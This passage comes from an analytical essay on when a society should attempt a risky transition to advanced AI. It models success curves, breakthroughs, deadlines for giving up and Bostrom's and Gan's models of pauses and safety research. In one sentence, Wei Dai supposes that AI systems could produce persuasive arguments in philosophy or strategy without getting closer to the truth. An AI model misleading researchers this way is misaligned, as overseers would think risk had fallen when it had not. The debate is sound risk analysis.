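
With the same k and midpoint as before, the chance of success stays close to 50 percent for more than a decade, rises quickly around year 20 and levels off at 95 percent. The next table shows the value of making the transition at different dates if δ is 2 percent and life before the transition has no value.

| Date of attempt | Chance of success | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
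| Today | 50% | 0.50 |
| Year 5 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Year 10 | 50% | 0.41 |
| Year 14 | 52% | 0.39 |
| Year 20 | 73% | 0.49 |
| Year 25 | 92% | 0.56 |
| Year 30 | 95% | 0.52 |
| Year 40 | 95% | 0.43 |

The proportional gain starts near zero, climbs to about 8 percent a year in year 19 and then falls. It equals 2 percent twice, in year 14 as it rises and in year 25 as it falls. Year 25 is the best date, and year 14 is the worst in the first four decades. A delay of less than about 20 years, or more than about 32, is worse than no delay.

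A society therefore can't test the value of waiting by waiting briefly. After five years of preparation, it would have lost about a tenth of the value of its plan and gained almost nothing. It might reasonably conclude that preparation doesn't work, even though the best plan is to continue for another twenty years.

Both curves have the same period of slow progress, but on this one the society loses 2 percent of a 50 percent chance with each year of waiting. The gain from solving the hard problem has to make up for two decades of these losses.

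A society that began in year 19, already in the period of rapid progress, would not face the trap. The proportional gain on this curve falls steadily from then on, so the society could rely on the one-year test.

### The jump in the best date

As δ rises, the later optimum moves slightly earlier and becomes less valuable, while going today is still worth 0.50. At a δ of 2.4 percent, going in year 24 is worth 0.504, so waiting is still better. At 2.5 percent, it is worth 0.492, so the best date is today. Dates between today and the later optimum are never best, because they lie in [a dip below the string](#the-condition-that-marks-the-best-date) on a logarithmic graph.

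Bostrom's death rate for existing people, 2.5 percent a year, is almost exactly at this threshold. At that rate, making the transition today is slightly better than waiting if life before the transition has no value. If that life has the small value Bostrom gives it in his simplest case, which makes the break-even success probability κ 2.9 percent, waiting until year 24 is slightly better. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best date is about year 31 under either assumption.

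The threshold depends heavily on the chance of success today. In the next table, the chance always rises to 95 percent along the same S-shaped path, but from different starting levels.

| Chance of success today | Go today if δ is above | Best date just below that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | Year 22 |
| 20% | 6.1% | Year 23 |
| 50% | 2.4% | Year 24 |
| 80% | 0.6% | Year 25 |

All four curves have a dip, but it matters least for the society that starts at 5 percent. Even a large yearly loss would not make an attempt today attractive for that society. The society that starts at 80 percent can gain at most 15 points, so it should wait only if δ is very small.

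A valuable life before the transition has an effect similar to a lower starting chance of success, because only the chance above κ counts. For the society that starts at 50 percent, a κ of 20 percent raises the threshold from 2.4 to 3.5 percent. If κ is 50 percent, an attempt today offers no gain over ordinary life. Subtracting κ then removes the raised base and leaves a simple logistic curve with one best date, which is year 26 at a δ of 2 percent.

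Near the threshold, the two good dates are almost equally valuable, so choosing the worse one loses little value. Choosing a date halfway between them loses much more. Suppose two groups agree about the risks, but one has a δ of 2 percent and the other 3 percent.

| Date of attempt | Value at a δ of 2% | Value at a δ of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Year 12 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Year 24 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

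The first group wants to wait 24 years or slightly longer, and the second wants to go today. Each group would rather accept the other's date than compromise on year 12, so each would also prefer a coin toss between today and year 24. On an exponential curve, by contrast, people with different values of δ can usually settle on a date in between and lose little.

A long delay is also risky if it might end early. Suppose the society plans to wait until year 25, but a new government might abandon the plan around year 14. By then, the chance of success would have risen by only two percentage points. If the chance of abandonment is above about a third, the society should attempt the transition today. A society that reaches year 14 should continue waiting. An attempt then has a 52 percent chance of success, while waiting for the planned date is worth about 0.74, measured from year 14.

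### Whether longer delays bring increasing returns

William MacAskill and Wei Dai disagreed about this part of the problem in the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025). MacAskill, a philosopher, wanted more people to work on dangers of advanced AI other than AI takeover, including extreme concentration of power, large-scale manipulation and the mistreatment of AI systems that might have feelings. Dai replied that at least one of these problems would probably remain unsolved without a pause of several decades. Protecting AI systems' welfare, for example, may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have long sought.

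MacAskill favored slowing AI development, especially with a pause once AI reached roughly human ability. But he objected to asking whether a pause would reduce each problem to an acceptable level, and preferred to ask how much expected value each extra period of delay would add.

He imagined a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI programs without more hardware. In his view, the value of slowing it grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. If the value is exactly logarithmic, stretching the explosion from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from one decade to two, and should be far easier. He thought the real curve flattened even more quickly, because most research has diminishing returns, a solved problem leaves nothing more to gain, and even a fairly short pause would keep people from being taken by surprise.

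MacAskill also appealed to the great uncertainty about how hard the problems are. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt reports a general argument that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. For instance, a problem might be equally likely to need between one and two years of work, between two and four, or between four and eight. Each doubling of the time then adds the same chance of a solution, even though it takes twice as long as the one before.

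There are exceptions. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard, where people can keep adding resources without strongly diminishing returns until the job is done. But the returns are steady rather than increasing, and a success curve that rises in a straight line has only one best date.

Dai answered that his original worry did not depend on the shape of the curve. He feared that a movement built around solving these problems would become overconfident in its own solutions, and that this would make it harder to agree on a pause later. But he thought the shape might explain much of their disagreement, and he gave three reasons to expect increasing returns:

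- Several problems may all need correct solutions before the future can go well.
- During a long pause, people might enhance human intelligence, and each new generation could speed up the work as it matured.
- Humanity might reach a point at which it understood enough to make a nearly optimal decision about AI, so the last bit of progress before that point would be extremely valuable.

These reasons have different effects on the best date.

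### Success that requires solving several problems

Dai illustrated his first reason with the function

f(x) = 1 − 1/2<sup>1 + x/10</sup>

and its fourth power, f<sup>4</sup>. If x is the length of the delay in years, f describes a problem with a 50 percent risk of failure today that halves every decade. If four such problems are independent and the society must solve all of them, its chance of success is f<sup>4</sup>.

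| Delay | One problem, f | Four problems, f<sup>4</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |
| 40 years | 97% | 88% |

With one problem, each decade adds half as many percentage points as the previous decade. With four, the first decade adds 25 points and the second adds 27. Dai is therefore right that having to solve every problem can produce increasing returns, even when work on each problem has diminishing returns. This happens because solving one problem is worth little while the others are likely to remain unsolved. Progress on each problem becomes more valuable as the chances of solving the others improve. In this example, the yearly gain grows for the first ten years and then shrinks, so f<sup>4</sup> is an S-shaped curve.

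It does not produce a second optimum, however. The logarithm of f<sup>4</sup> is four times the logarithm of f, so the proportional gain from waiting is four times as large at every date:

S′/S = 4f′/f.

More generally, if success requires solving N independent problems that follow the same curve, the proportional gain is N times as large. The proportional gain still never increases if that was true for one problem. The best date is the one that a society with a single problem would choose if its δ were N times smaller. The next table shows the results for a δ of 1 percent.

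| Number of problems | Success today | Best wait | Success then | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 years | 87% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 25% | 29 years | 87% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 6% | 38 years | 87% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 51 years | 87% | 0.52 |

The society makes the transition at an overall risk of about 13 percent in every row, so the more problems it has to solve, the lower the risk from each must be. It can accept a 13 percent risk of failing to solve a single problem, but with four it must reduce the risk from each to about 3.5 percent, which takes another 18 or 19 years.

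So Dai's example supports a much longer delay, but it doesn't show that short delays do little. A society that must solve all four problems gains proportionally more from its first year of waiting than a society that must solve only one. It should still take a short pause if that is all it can get.

The example also shows that diminishing returns alone do not establish MacAskill's claim about doublings. Suppose f gives the chance of success for an intelligence explosion that lasts x years. Stretching the explosion from six months to a year raises the chance by 1.6 percentage points, while stretching it from ten years to twenty raises it by 12.5. If the risk halved every six months instead of every ten years, the first change would add 12.5 points and the second almost nothing. Returns diminish from the start in both cases. MacAskill and Dai therefore disagree partly about whether people,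 with the help of AI, could largely solve these problems in months or would need decades.

The four-problem delay is so long because we assume that the problems are solved independently and that failing to solve any one of them ruins everything. If a single insight would solve all four, the chance of success is f, and the best wait is again 20 years. If each unsolved problem would destroy only a quarter of the future's value, the expected value also follows f, because the society gains from each solution separately. Dai assumes that a single mistake could forfeit most of the future's potential value. That seems plausible for some of the dangers on MacAskill's list, such as a permanent dictatorship, but people might be able to correct other mistakes later.

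When each of several problems has a dip, combining them can preserve it. If success required solving four independent problems, each with the raised S-shaped curve from the earlier example, the dip would remain. But going today would have only a 6 percent chance of success and would be the best choice only if δ were above 9.7 percent.

Gan's curve, on which the total hazard falls by a constant fraction, is closely related. The hazard would fall this way if it came from many small, independent dangers that all shrank at the same rate. On this curve, the chance of success has increasing returns until it reaches about 37 percent. In Gan's main scenario, the chance starts at 25 percent, and the usual amount of research would take about four months to raise it to 37 percent. Bagnoli and Bergstrom list this curve as log-concave, under the name "extreme value distribution", so its increasing returns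 do not create a second optimum either.

### Faster researchers and better judgment

Dai's second reason can create a dip because it makes the work itself speed up. Bagnoli and Bergstrom prove a theorem that helps separate the cases. If the chance of success is a log-concave function of total preparation, and the amount of preparation done each year stays the same or falls, then the chance of success is also log-concave over time. This is not guaranteed if the yearly amount grows.

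Suppose the transition risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a continuous rate of only 1 percent a year for 25 years, while a generation of children with enhanced intelligence grows up, then at 10 percent a year once they begin work as researchers. With a δ of 1.5 percent, making the transition today is worth 0.50, waiting until year 25 is worth 0.42, and waiting until year 36 is worth 0.51. A short pause would therefore be a mistake, although a long one is slightly better than none. If δ were 2 percent, the long pause would no longer be worthwhile.

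The case for delay depends heavily on how soon enhancement would work and how much it would help, and the example assumes both. The delay also has to last long enough for the children to become productive researchers. A pause that ended after fifteen years would bring the harms of waiting without any help from them.

AI systems might provide a similar boost much sooner. In a separate exchange with Dai in 2026, Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, guessed that a pause could be ten times as useful once AI was capable enough to help with the problems. He would therefore prefer an international pause in two years to one now, and he thought pausing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. On this view, the preparation done before AI can help falls on the flat early part of the curve.

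Dai questioned why there should be only one pause, since an early one could build the institutions needed for a later one. He also doubted that AI would speed up the right work. People can quickly check progress in mathematics or programming, but they have no comparable test for philosophy or long-term strategy. AI systems might therefore become better at producing persuasive arguments in those fields without getting closer to the truth. Researchers would then believe they had reached the steep part of the curve when the risk had hardly changed. The tools used in [preparation that depends on advanced AI](#preparation-that-speeds-up-near-the-transition) may also be dangerous themselves.

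Dai's third reason concerns the quality of a society's decisions as well as the safety of the transition. Suppose a society that must solve the four problems in his example would make the transition today out of poor judgment. With a δ of 1 percent, going today is worth 0.06, while waiting 38 years is worth 0.59. If a few years of debate would lead the society to recognize this, the last year of debate could be worth more than all the earlier ones together, because a pause that ended just before people changed their minds would achieve almost nothing.

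But nobody knows how much debate this would take, or whether it would succeed. If a society that had not yet reached the necessary understanding were equally likely to reach it in each further year of debate, a longer pause would have diminishing expected returns, even though the understanding arrived suddenly. Expecting increasing returns requires some reason to think the turning point is unlikely to come early.

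## Sudden steps and breakthroughs

The steeper an S-shaped curve is, the shorter its period of rapid progress. In the extreme case all the progress happens at once, for instance because of a single discovery. Let the chance of success be s₀ before this breakthrough and s₁ after it.

### A breakthrough on a known date

Suppose first that everyone knows the breakthrough will come at date τ. The proportional gain from waiting is zero at every date except τ, where the curve jumps and its slope is undefined. So no date satisfies the condition S′/S = δ, and a society that relied on it would make the transition immediately, because the gain always appears to be below δ.

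The society has to compare two plans directly. Going today is worth s₀, and going at τ is worth s₁e<sup>−δτ</sup>, so it should wait only if

τ < ln(s₁/s₀)/δ.

If the breakthrough would raise the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent and δ is 2 percent, the limit is 29 years. Any date between today and τ is worse than today, and any date after τ is worse than τ.

On a smooth curve, [missing the best date by a few years](#curves-with-diminishing-returns) loses little value. With a breakthrough, the loss depends on whether the society goes early or late. If the breakthrough is due in year 20, going in that year is worth 0.60. Going a year late loses 2 percent of that, while going a year early loses 43 percent. A society that is slightly unsure of the breakthrough's date should therefore plan to go a little late.

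If life before the transition has value, we must subtract the break-even success probability κ from both chances, and the limit becomes ln[(s₁ − κ)/(s₀ − κ)]/δ. A κ of 20 percent raises the limit from 29 to 42 years. If κ is 50 percent or more, an attempt today is no better than never attempting the transition. The society should then wait for the breakthrough, however distant, as long as κ is below 90 percent.

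### Several breakthroughs

When the chance of success rises only in known steps, the best date is either today or the date of one of the steps. For example, if the chance is 40 percent now, 70 percent from year 10 and 95 percent from year 40, the best date is today, year 10 or year 40.

| Waiting cost rate, δ | Go today | Go in year 10 | Go in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | **0.40** | 0.38 | 0.09 |
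| 2% | 0.40 | **0.57** | 0.43 |
| 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.67 | **0.78** |

Year 10 is best when δ is between 1.0 and 5.6 percent. The society should go today if δ is higher, and wait for the second breakthrough if δ is lower.

If the first step raised the chance of success only to 45 percent, year 10 would lie in [a dip below the string](#the-condition-that-marks-the-best-date) and would never be the best date. The best date would instead jump from today to year 40 as δ fell below 2.2 percent. A society that considered the steps one at a time could then go too early. At a δ of 2 percent, waiting for the first step is worth 0.37, less than the 0.40 from going today, but waiting for both is worth 0.43.

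### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

Nobody usually knows when a discovery will come. Let λ now be the yearly rate at which the breakthrough arrives, instead of the rate at which a rival moves first, and suppose that the society recognizes the breakthrough immediately. The average wait is 1/λ years. A plan to wait for the breakthrough and then go is worth

s₁λ/(λ + δ).

If δ is all background hazard, the fraction λ/(λ + δ) is the chance that the breakthrough comes before the disaster. At a λ of 5 percent and a δ of 2 percent, this is 5/7, or about 71 percent.

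Waiting is better than going today if

λ(s₁ − s₀) > δs₀.

The left side is the yearly chance of the breakthrough multiplied by the improvement it brings, and the right side is the yearly loss from postponing an attempt. In the example with 50 and 90 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if λ is above 2.5 percent, so the society should accept an average wait of up to 40 years. This is longer than the 29-year limit for a known date, because the benefit of a breakthrough arriving some years earlier than average is greater than the loss if it arrives the same number of years later.

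For example, if a breakthrough is certain to come in year 40, the plan is worth 0.40. If it is equally likely to come in year 10 or year 70, the average date is the same, but the plan is worth 0.48 on average. A breakthrough in year 10 raises the plan's value by 0.33, to 0.74, while one in year 70 lowers it by only 0.18, to 0.22. In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda describe the same asymmetry for money that arrives early or late.

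Most people do not seem to value random dates this way. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, point out that standard discounting implies that people prefer a random date to a fixed date equal to its average. In their experiment with real payments, almost all the subjects violated this prediction. The finding matters for the part of δ that represents impatience, since a society might share the subjects' dislike of uncertain dates, but much less for the part that represents background hazard. If δ is all hazard, 0.48 and 0.40 are overall chances of success, and anyone who only wants the transition to succeed should prefer 0.48.

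If λ is constant, the average remaining wait for a breakthrough is 1/λ no matter how long a society has already waited. A society that was right to start waiting should therefore continue until the breakthrough comes, even if that takes a century.

When one breakthrough may follow another, the society has to decide again after each whether to keep waiting. Suppose the first would raise its chance of success from 50 to 70 percent and the second from 70 to 90 percent, and the next one always arrives at a rate of 6 percent a year. With a δ of 2 percent, the society should wait for the first but not for the second. Each breakthrough adds 20 points, but a society that already has a 70 percent chance of success loses more by waiting.

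Companies face a milder version of this problem when they decide whether to buy a new technology or wait for a better one. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. The first large American producer adopted it in 1964, and by 1968 the furnace accounted for only 12 percent of the country's steel capacity. One explanation Hoppe reports is that companies wait until a new technology has improved enough. In one model she surveys, a company that can adopt only once keeps waiting after the expected benefits first exceed the cost. Likewise, a society should not make the transition merely because its chance of success has passed κ.

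News about the next version can also change the decision. Hoppe describes a model in which the announcement of a discovery leads companies to postpone buying what is already available. In our example, a society that puts the chance of the breakthrough at 2 percent a year should go today. If it then learns that the breakthrough will be ready in five years, it should wait, because waiting is worth 0.81 and going today is worth 0.50.

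### The value of recognizing a breakthrough

A society may be unable to tell whether the breakthrough has happened. Researchers might find a method that makes the transition much safer, for example, without being able to show that it works. The society then has to choose a date in advance, and its chance of success at date t, averaged over the possible arrival dates, is

S(t) = s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)e<sup>−λt</sup>.

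The sudden step is now a smooth curve with diminishing returns, the [exponential curve with a floor](#curves-that-level-off-above-zero-risk). The next table compares the best plans when λ is 5 percent and the other values are unchanged.

| What the society knows | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot recognize the breakthrough | Go in year 9 | 0.54 |
| It recognizes the breakthrough on arrival | Go when it arrives | 0.64 |
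| It knows the arrival date in advance | Wait if that is within 29 years, otherwise go today | 0.68 |

Going today is worth 0.50 in every row, so waiting adds 0.14 if the society can recognize the breakthrough but only 0.04 if it cannot. A society that cannot recognize it makes the attempt in year 9, when there is a 36 percent chance that the breakthrough has arrived. If it has, the society has probably waited longer than necessary. Otherwise, the society has lost nine years and still has a 50 percent chance of success.

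Whether or not the society can recognize the breakthrough when it arrives, it should start waiting only if λ(s₁ − s₀) is greater than δs₀. Recognition affects how long it should wait and how much it gains. If λ is exactly 2.5 percent, waiting gains nothing and recognition has no value. At 10 percent, recognition raises the value of the best plan from 0.62 to 0.75, and at 50 percent from 0.78 to 0.87. The increase is smaller at 50 percent because the breakthrough will probably arrive within a few years, which makes it easier to plan for without seeing it.

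Learning to recognize a breakthrough can therefore be worth a long delay. At a λ of 5 percent, the society could spend nearly nine years developing a perfect test, with no chance of the breakthrough arriving in that time, and still break even. Real tests are less useful because they can [miss a breakthrough or report one that has not happened](#choosing-a-date-when-the-curve-is-uncertain).

### Deadlines for giving up

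A society that has waited for decades may begin to doubt that the breakthrough is possible. Economists study this doubt with a model that Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) made standard in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments* (Hudja and Woods, 2024) describes the version with one decision-maker, who repeatedly chooses between an option with a known payoff and an uncertain one that either pays off at random times or never pays off. Each attempt without a payoff makes the decision-maker more pessimistic, until at some cutoff it is best to switch permanently to the known option. Hudja and Woods compare this to an oil executive deciding how long to keep drilling at a site that has produced nothing.

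In the timing problem, waiting for the breakthrough corresponds to drilling. The known option is to make the transition without it, which is dangerous but has a known chance of success.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the breakthrough is possible. If so, it arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year, and otherwise it never arrives. The society recognizes it on arrival, and s₀, s₁ and δ are still 50, 90 and 2 percent. Let g be the probability that the breakthrough is possible, given that it has not yet come. The current arrival rate is then gλ, and the society should stop waiting when

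gλ(s₁ − s₀) = δs₀.

The arrival rate, gλ, starts at 5 percent, twice the rate needed to justify waiting. After five years without a breakthrough, g has fallen from 50 to 38 percent. After eleven years, g is 25 percent and the arrival rate has fallen to the 2.5 percent threshold, so the society should stop waiting and make the transition with its original 50 percent chance of success.

The chance that the breakthrough comes before this deadline is one in three. Waiting with the deadline is worth 0.54, compared with 0.50 for going today. Waiting for as long as it takes is worth only 0.375, because half the time the breakthrough never comes. The society should therefore wait only if it is prepared to go ahead at the deadline without the breakthrough.

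The deadline depends on how confident the society was at the start. If it initially gave the breakthrough a 75 percent chance of being possible, it should wait 22 years, and if it gave it 90 percent, 33 years. If it began at 25 percent or less, it should not wait at all. The deadline also depends on δ, the loss from waiting. For a society that began at 50 percent, the deadline is 8 years when δ is 2.5 percent and 44 years when δ is 0.1 percent.

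Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, found a similar effect for companies. As time passes without a new advance, a company may revise its expectations and buy a technology it earlier declined, even though the technology has not improved.

Failure may also mean that the problem is hard rather than impossible. If a hard problem still yielded a breakthrough at a rate of 2 percent a year, the deadline in the example would move from 11 to 34 years. At 3 percent, there would be no deadline, because even a society certain that the problem was hard should keep waiting.

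In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) studies a solver who cannot tell whether repeated failure reflects a bad approach or a hard problem. A solver who knew the difficulty would never return to an abandoned approach, but one who doesn't know it does best by alternating between new approaches and old ones, because failure with the new ones suggests that an old one may only have needed more time. A few abandoned research programs are therefore weak evidence that no breakthrough is possible. Wu does not derive a date for giving up, since the model has no explicit alternative to solving the problem.

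The case for a deadline also depends on what happens when the search ends. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) finds that a rational searcher may continue forever with less and less effort, and warns that setting an "alarm clock" to end the search may be short-sighted. But a society can't lower the background hazard by doing less research. If making the transition without the breakthrough is better than never making it, each year of waiting does the same harm however small the research budget is, so the society still needs a deadline. If it is worse, the society has no reason to attempt the transition without the breakthrough, and a small research effort could reasonably continue indefinitely.

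### When failure is encouraging

Years without success can also make the breakthrough more likely to come soon. If researchers have a list of fifty methods, know that exactly one works, and can try one each year, their chance of finding it is 2 percent in the first year, 2.5 percent in the eleventh and 10 percent in the forty-first. With the same s₀, s₁ and δ, planning to wait only one year is worth 0.498, slightly less than the 0.50 from going today, but planning to wait until the search succeeds is worth 0.56. The one-year test therefore fails here, as it does at the start of some S-shaped curves. A society that starts the search should continue until it succeeds.

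In *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes*, Hagspiel, Huisman and Nunes allow the arrival rate to change if no new technology appears within a certain period. The rate rises if the society is working through a complete list of possible answers, since each failure leaves fewer to try, but it can fall if the problem is open-ended, since failures may mean that there is no answer.

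Finding nothing is also encouraging when researchers are looking for a fatal flaw. The survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) contrasts models in which the only possible news is good with models in which it is bad. As time passes without news, the decision-maker eventually abandons the uncertain option in the good-news models, but grows more confident in the bad-news models and keeps using the option unless bad news arrives. A society that searches for flaws in its plan for the transition may likewise become confident enough to go ahead because it has found none.

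### Who does the waiting

Hudja and Woods report that subjects in laboratory versions of the one-person problem tend to give up on the uncertain option earlier than the theory recommends, possibly because they misjudge the chance of success. Giving up in those experiments brings a known reward, whereas a society that gives up on a breakthrough has to make a dangerous transition without it. Fear of that transition might make the society wait too long instead.

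Several groups searching for the same breakthrough may also search too slowly. Each pays for its own research but would benefit from anyone's discovery, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a version of the model in which identical groups follow the same strategy and see one another's results. Together, these groups do no more research before giving up than one group would do alone, and they take longer to do it. Keller and colleagues also find equilibria in which the groups follow different strategies, and according to Hörner and Skrzypacz, taking turns can give better results. Taking turns could therefore shorten the wait for a society facing a background hazard.

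## Preparation that speeds up near the transition

The curves so far give the transition risk at each calendar date. But some preparation becomes possible only when the technology is nearly ready. For example, engineers can learn more about an aircraft by testing a finished one on the ground than by studying its plans. The speed of preparation then depends on how close the technology is, and the society must decide both how quickly to reach the point where it could make the transition and how long to wait once it gets there.

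### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom divides the time before the launch of superintelligence into two phases. During Phase 1, nobody can build the system. Safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory, without knowing the design that will eventually matter, so he expects moderate progress. Phase 2 begins when a system is ready to deploy. Researchers can then examine the system itself, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress at first, which slows as researchers run out of easy improvements.

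| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no deployable system | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a: very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% |
| 2b: fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d: very slow progress | No limit | 2% |

He chose these numbers to illustrate the pattern and does not derive them from data. In the appendix, Bostrom gives the risk at launch as

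p = p(0)e<sup>−(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …)</sup>,

where each t is the time spent in one phase and each r is the continuous rate of progress during it. Phase 2a removes 30 percent of the risk in less than four months. By the end of Phase 2b, the risk is about half of what it was when the system became ready.

The next table shows the best pause after the system is ready, in five of Bostrom's eight scenarios. The risks in the top row are for a launch today, before any of the work in Phase 1. In these scenarios, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year while they wait, and they discount the future at 3 percent. Life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and each extra year of life counts for somewhat less than the one before.

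| Phase 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years at 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years at 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years at 5% | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years at 10% | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

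A longer Phase 1 shortens the pause because less risk remains when the system is ready. After 20 years of 10 percent annual progress, even an initial risk of 95 percent falls to less than 12 percent.

### Why the best pause ends with a phase

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in the table. These lengths match the ends of Phases 2a, 2b and 2c. A pause is best in 44 of the 56 entries in Bostrom's full table, and 32 of those pauses last exactly until the end of a phase.

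A simpler example shows why. Suppose the continuous rate of progress is 200 percent a year for the first six months after the system is ready and 5 percent a year afterwards. The waiting cost rate δ is 5.5 percent, the sum of Bostrom's death rate and discount rate, and the break-even success probability κ is zero. The [acceptable risk](#curves-with-diminishing-returns) is then δ/(r + δ), which is 2.7 percent during the fast period and 52 percent during the slow one. If the risk after six months is between about 3 and 52 percent, waiting is worthwhile until then but not afterwards, so the best pause is exactly six months. The fast period cuts the risk to 37 percent of its starting level, so this holds for every starting risk above about 7 percent.

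The best pause is equally insensitive to δ, the proportional loss from each year of waiting. If the risk after six months is 20 percent, the proportional gain from waiting drops then from 50 percent a year to 1.25 percent, so six months is the best pause for any δ in between. On a logarithmic graph, the success curve has a sharp corner at six months, where lines of many different slopes can touch it without crossing it. People who disagree widely about δ may still agree on the pause. But if δ is only 0.1 percent, the society should wait about 46 years longer.

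As with a [breakthrough on a known date](#sudden-steps-and-breakthroughs), launching early is worse than launching late. In the same example with a δ of 5.5 percent, launching a month early reduces the value of the plan by 4.1 percent, while launching a month late reduces it by less than 0.4 percent.

Bostrom concludes that the best pause is often a few months or a few years. This conclusion depends heavily on how long he assumes the fast phases last. In the scenario with no Phase 1 and an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If Phase 2b lasted three years instead of one, the best pause would be 3.3 years.

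The corners also limit the effect of a change in the death rate. The next table shows Bostrom's results for the scenario with 10 years of 5 percent progress, assuming the death rate changes when the system becomes ready.

| Death rate during the pause | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 a year, as today | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
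| 1 in 20 | No pause | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400, with 1.5% discounting | 3.7 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 10.7 years | 17.7 years |

Doubling the death rate changes only the first column. A much lower death rate lengthens the other pauses too, often to the end of the next phase. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in the death rate at this point would more likely be an increase, because dangerous uses of AI can spread faster than new medicines can get through clinical trials.

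### Hurrying through the early phase

If a year of work reduces risk more once the system exists, a society can benefit from building the system sooner. Suppose a society plans to launch in year 10, the risk today is 50 percent, and Phase 1 work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the system is ready in year 10 and the society launches it at once, the risk is 30 percent. If the society speeds up development so that the system is ready 1.3 years earlier, then pauses until year 10, the risk at launch is 17 percent. The launch date is the same in both plans, so this advantage does not depend on how much the society loses by waiting.

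Bostrom also calculates the best plan for a society that can shorten Phase 1 as much as it likes. The next table compares the launch dates with and without this option when Phase 1 would normally take 20 years and progress is 5 percent a year. The risks at launch follow from his assumptions about progress.

| Risk today | Launch if Phase 1 takes 20 years | Risk then | Launch if Phase 1 can be shortened | Risk then |
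|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Year 20 | 2% | 3.6 months | 3% |
| 20% | Year 20.3 | 5% | Year 1.3 | 10% |
| 50% | Year 20.9 | 10% | Year 1.3 | 26% |
| 80% | Year 21.3 | 15% | Year 7.2 | 31% |
| 95% | Year 21.3 | 18% | Year 10 | 32% |

Here the society also launches much earlier and accepts roughly twice the risk, because it loses so much by waiting. If δ is instead 0.1 percent, κ is zero and the risk today is 50 percent, the society should use all 20 years of Phase 1 and then pause for about 28 years. It has no reason to hurry through Phase 1, because work is faster there than in Phase 2d, where it will spend most of the pause.

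Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This assumes that building the system quickly doesn't make it more dangerous or leave researchers without the earlier theory that would make the pause productive. It also assumes that the finished system is reasonably safe to keep and study, and that the pause actually happens. If the society in the third row skips Phase 1 and then launches without a pause, the risk is 50 percent. After 20 years of ordinary preparation, the risk would have been 18 percent even without a pause.

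### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Bad regulation may produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work. AI development may move into military projects. An international agreement may lead to cheating, or to conflict over accusations of cheating. Enforcement may require dangerous new powers of control, and a temporary pause may turn into a permanent ban. If computer hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively when it ends.

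Some of these dangers depend on who pauses. A leading developer can pause alone until [a rival catches up](#what-waiting-costs), but a lead of a few months might cover only Phase 2a and not the year of fast progress after it. The longer pause would need rivals or governments to cooperate, which brings in more of the dangers on his list.

### Gan's model of development

In Bostrom's main scenarios, all the transition risk comes from the launch, so a society can build the system and delay launching it without adding danger. Gan instead assumes that danger accumulates throughout development, which takes 18 months at full speed in his main scenario.

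At full speed, the company uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for research that makes its systems more capable, and 5 percent for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power, and help from the company's own systems makes this research up to ten times faster by the end. Development therefore accelerates, and at full speed the company covers the second half of the distance in the last three months.

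Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that protects every later system. Giving this research more computing power has diminishing returns, partly because the company learns some things just by observing systems already in use. If the company moved all its computing power to safety research, that research would have 20 times its usual amount, but the company would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

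Let F be the level of capability, which rises from 0 to 1, and K the stock of safety knowledge. In slightly different notation from Gan's, the hazard per month is

[u(F) + v(F)F′]e<sup>−K</sup>.

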